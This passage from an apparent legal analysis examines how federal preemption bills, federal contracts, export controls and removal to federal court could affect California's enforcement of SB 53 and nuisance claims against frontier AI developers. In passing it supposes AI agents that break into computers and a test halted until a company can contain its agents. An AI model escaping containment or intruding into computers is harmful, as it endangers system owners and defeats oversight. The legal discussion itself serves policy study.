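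On July 23, the two members introduced a more targeted bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four other sponsors. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees the same day. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53 among the laws the bill is meant to displace. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers involving catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. It would preserve "generally applicable laws", which cover everyone and don't single out AI.

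The UCL and nuisance law are both general in that sense, but a UCL claim may depend on an AI statute. The likely effects differ accordingly:

| Claim | If the FRONTIER Act passed as introduced |
|---|---|
| SB 53's civil penalty | Probably blocked |
| UCL claim based on breaking SB 53 | Probably blocked |
| UCL claim based on breaking the new federal law | Uncertain |
| UCL claim over false safety statements | Probably survives |
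| Public nuisance | Probably survives |

SB 53 itself resolves the case in the second row, because the act does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. If preemption removed a company's framework duty, the company would have broken no state law for the UCL to borrow. The act's savings clause can't restore the duty, because a state statute can't override federal preemption.

The FRONTIER Act, in the third row, is more promising for California than it looks. It would require large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework under federal law. Plaintiffs can use the UCL to sue over violations of federal duties, as Bank of America's customers did. California would argue that enforcing a duty Congress created doesn't add a new duty. The company would answer that Congress chose its own remedy, a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, and let state attorneys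 general seek it if they opt in. Because that penalty accrues daily, California could at least threaten a much larger total than under SB 53, where daily accrual is uncertain.

The state's case is safer if it targets false statements. In *Altria Group v. Good* (2008), smokers accused a tobacco company of falsely advertising "light" cigarettes. A federal law barred states from imposing requirements "based on smoking and health" on cigarette advertising. The U.S. Supreme Court still let the smokers sue because their claim relied on a general duty not to deceive.

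A nuisance claim should avoid preemption for a similar reason, though the wording of the final law will matter. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court read a ban on state "requirements" for medical devices as covering judge-made law as well as statutes. A nuisance order that appointed an outside monitor to audit a developer would also resemble the auditing duties that the FRONTIER Act takes away from the states. An order to stop a dangerous test until the company can contain its agents would be easier to defend.

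The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The bill would make this the only route for any federal actor, but the summary does not extend that limit to state judges. If the Secretary had examined a model and lifted a suspension, though, the company would have a serious argument that a state order conflicted with a federal decision.

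A Senate draft is harder to assess. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that the draft would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. LawAI, a research group, has argued for narrower preemption and points out that the failed federal moratorium of 2025 would have spared generally applicable laws. Proposals with very different aims have therefore kept protection for claims like nuisance.

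If Congress passed a preemption law after a California judge issued an order, the company could ask the judge to lift the order. It would be in a much better position than a company that had deleted its own promise, because Congress would have changed the rule, as it did in the dispute over the Wheeling bridge.

### Federal contracts and existing federal immunities

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. Suppose the Defense Department has ordered an unfiltered copy of the April model for defensive biology research, with delivery due in May. SB 53 would not stop the company from delivering it. But the exception covers only the conflict, so the company couldn't use that contract to justify selling the unfiltered model to the public.

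Nuisance law has no equivalent of the SB 53 exception, so in a nuisance case the company would need a federal defense, such as the one the U.S. Supreme Court recognized for military contractors in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). That defense protects a contractor that followed reasonably precise government specifications and warned of dangers it knew about. It probably wouldn't cover a model that the company designed by itself and then sold to the government.

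Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services, such as websites that host users' posts, from liability for information that someone else provides. California's high court has applied it to injunctions. The statute fits an AI model badly because the company's own system generates the answers, and it has almost nothing to do with agents that break into computers.

### What a federal withdrawal means for a state order

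In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, which returned on July 1. Export controls govern what people may send abroad and, for some technology, what they may share with foreign nationals inside the United States. The department's rules let it notify a single company that a particular item now needs a license, without first going to court or proving that the company broke a promise. Congress has also exempted most export decisions from the ordinary process for challenging agencies in court. A service open to the public can't easily tell which users are foreign nationals, so a restriction on foreign access can lead a company to withdraw a model from Americans as well.

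This federal power serves national security, and the government can lift a restriction without considering whether the developer kept its commitments to the state. A developer might still argue to a California judge that federal clearance settles the matter.

The argument that federal permission to offer a model blocks the order should fail legally. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost an arm after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug. The drug company argued that she couldn't sue under state law because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the drug's label. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because the company could have strengthened its warning without breaking federal law. Similarly, a developer with permission to offer a model could still add the filter it promised. An export license is also a weaker basis for blocking state law than the drug approval in *Wyeth*,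 which followed a detailed safety review.

Clearance could be important evidence. If federal scientists had tested the April model on biology and found little danger, a judge might see less harm in leaving it on sale until trial. But clearance based only on tests of its hacking skills would not be evidence about the missing filter. The state should ask what the scientists tested for and which version of the model they used.

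### Moving the case to federal court

A developer could also delay a state order by removing the case to federal court, but most of the usual routes are narrow.

Federal courts can hear state-law disputes between citizens of different states. A state is not a citizen of any state, so OpenAI can't use this ground against the Attorney General. The five companies sued by the nonprofits would also have trouble using it, because a defendant sued in its home state generally can't move the case to federal court on this ground, and most of the five have their headquarters in California. Because the rule refers to defendants who have been "served", some companies have tried to avoid it by moving the case before anyone delivers the papers. Federal judges disagree about whether that works.

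A UCL claim that borrowed a new federal AI law, as in the third row of the table, would have a less obvious drawback for California even if the claim were sound. The company could argue, as OpenAI did in Florida, that the complaint raises a federal question.

Federal officer removal could cause the longest delay. It lets defendants who acted under the direction of a federal agency move a case from state to federal court. A company could try it if an agency had asked for the hacking tests that went wrong. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Watson v. Philip Morris* (2007) that following federal rules isn't enough. But a company that invokes this ground can appeal an order returning the case to state court, whereas most such orders can't be appealed.

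A dispute over whether a case belongs in state or federal court can take years. In July 2017, San Mateo County and two other California local governments sued oil companies in state court over rising seas, partly for public nuisance. The companies removed the cases to federal court. A federal judge ordered them back to state court in March 2018 but put that order on hold during an appeal. The Ninth Circuit ruled against the companies in 2020 and, after the U.S. Supreme Court made it reconsider, again in 2022. The Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal in April 2023, almost six years after the suits began.

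The nonprofits have an unexpected advantage if the companies remove the case to federal court. Federal courts require a more concrete injury than the UCL does, and the companies would normally argue that an advocacy group has no such injury. But a federal court that lacks power to hear a removed case has to send it back to state court, not dismiss it, so making that argument would return the companies to the court they had tried to leave.

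Even a weak removal can prevent the state from getting an order before launch, because it cancels any hearing in the state court. The state's lawyers could immediately ask the federal judge for a restraining order, since a federal court can preserve the existing situation while it decides whether the case belongs there. They should have those papers ready before they sue. If they wait two months for the case to return to state court, as Florida did, a model that was a week from launch will have been on sale for most of that time.

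A developer could also sue first, as xAI did over AB 2013, and ask a federal judge to stop California from enforcing SB 53 against it. But once the state has begun its own enforcement case, federal judges usually refuse to interfere, under a doctrine that began with *Younger v. Harris* (1971), and leave the company to raise its constitutional defenses in state court.
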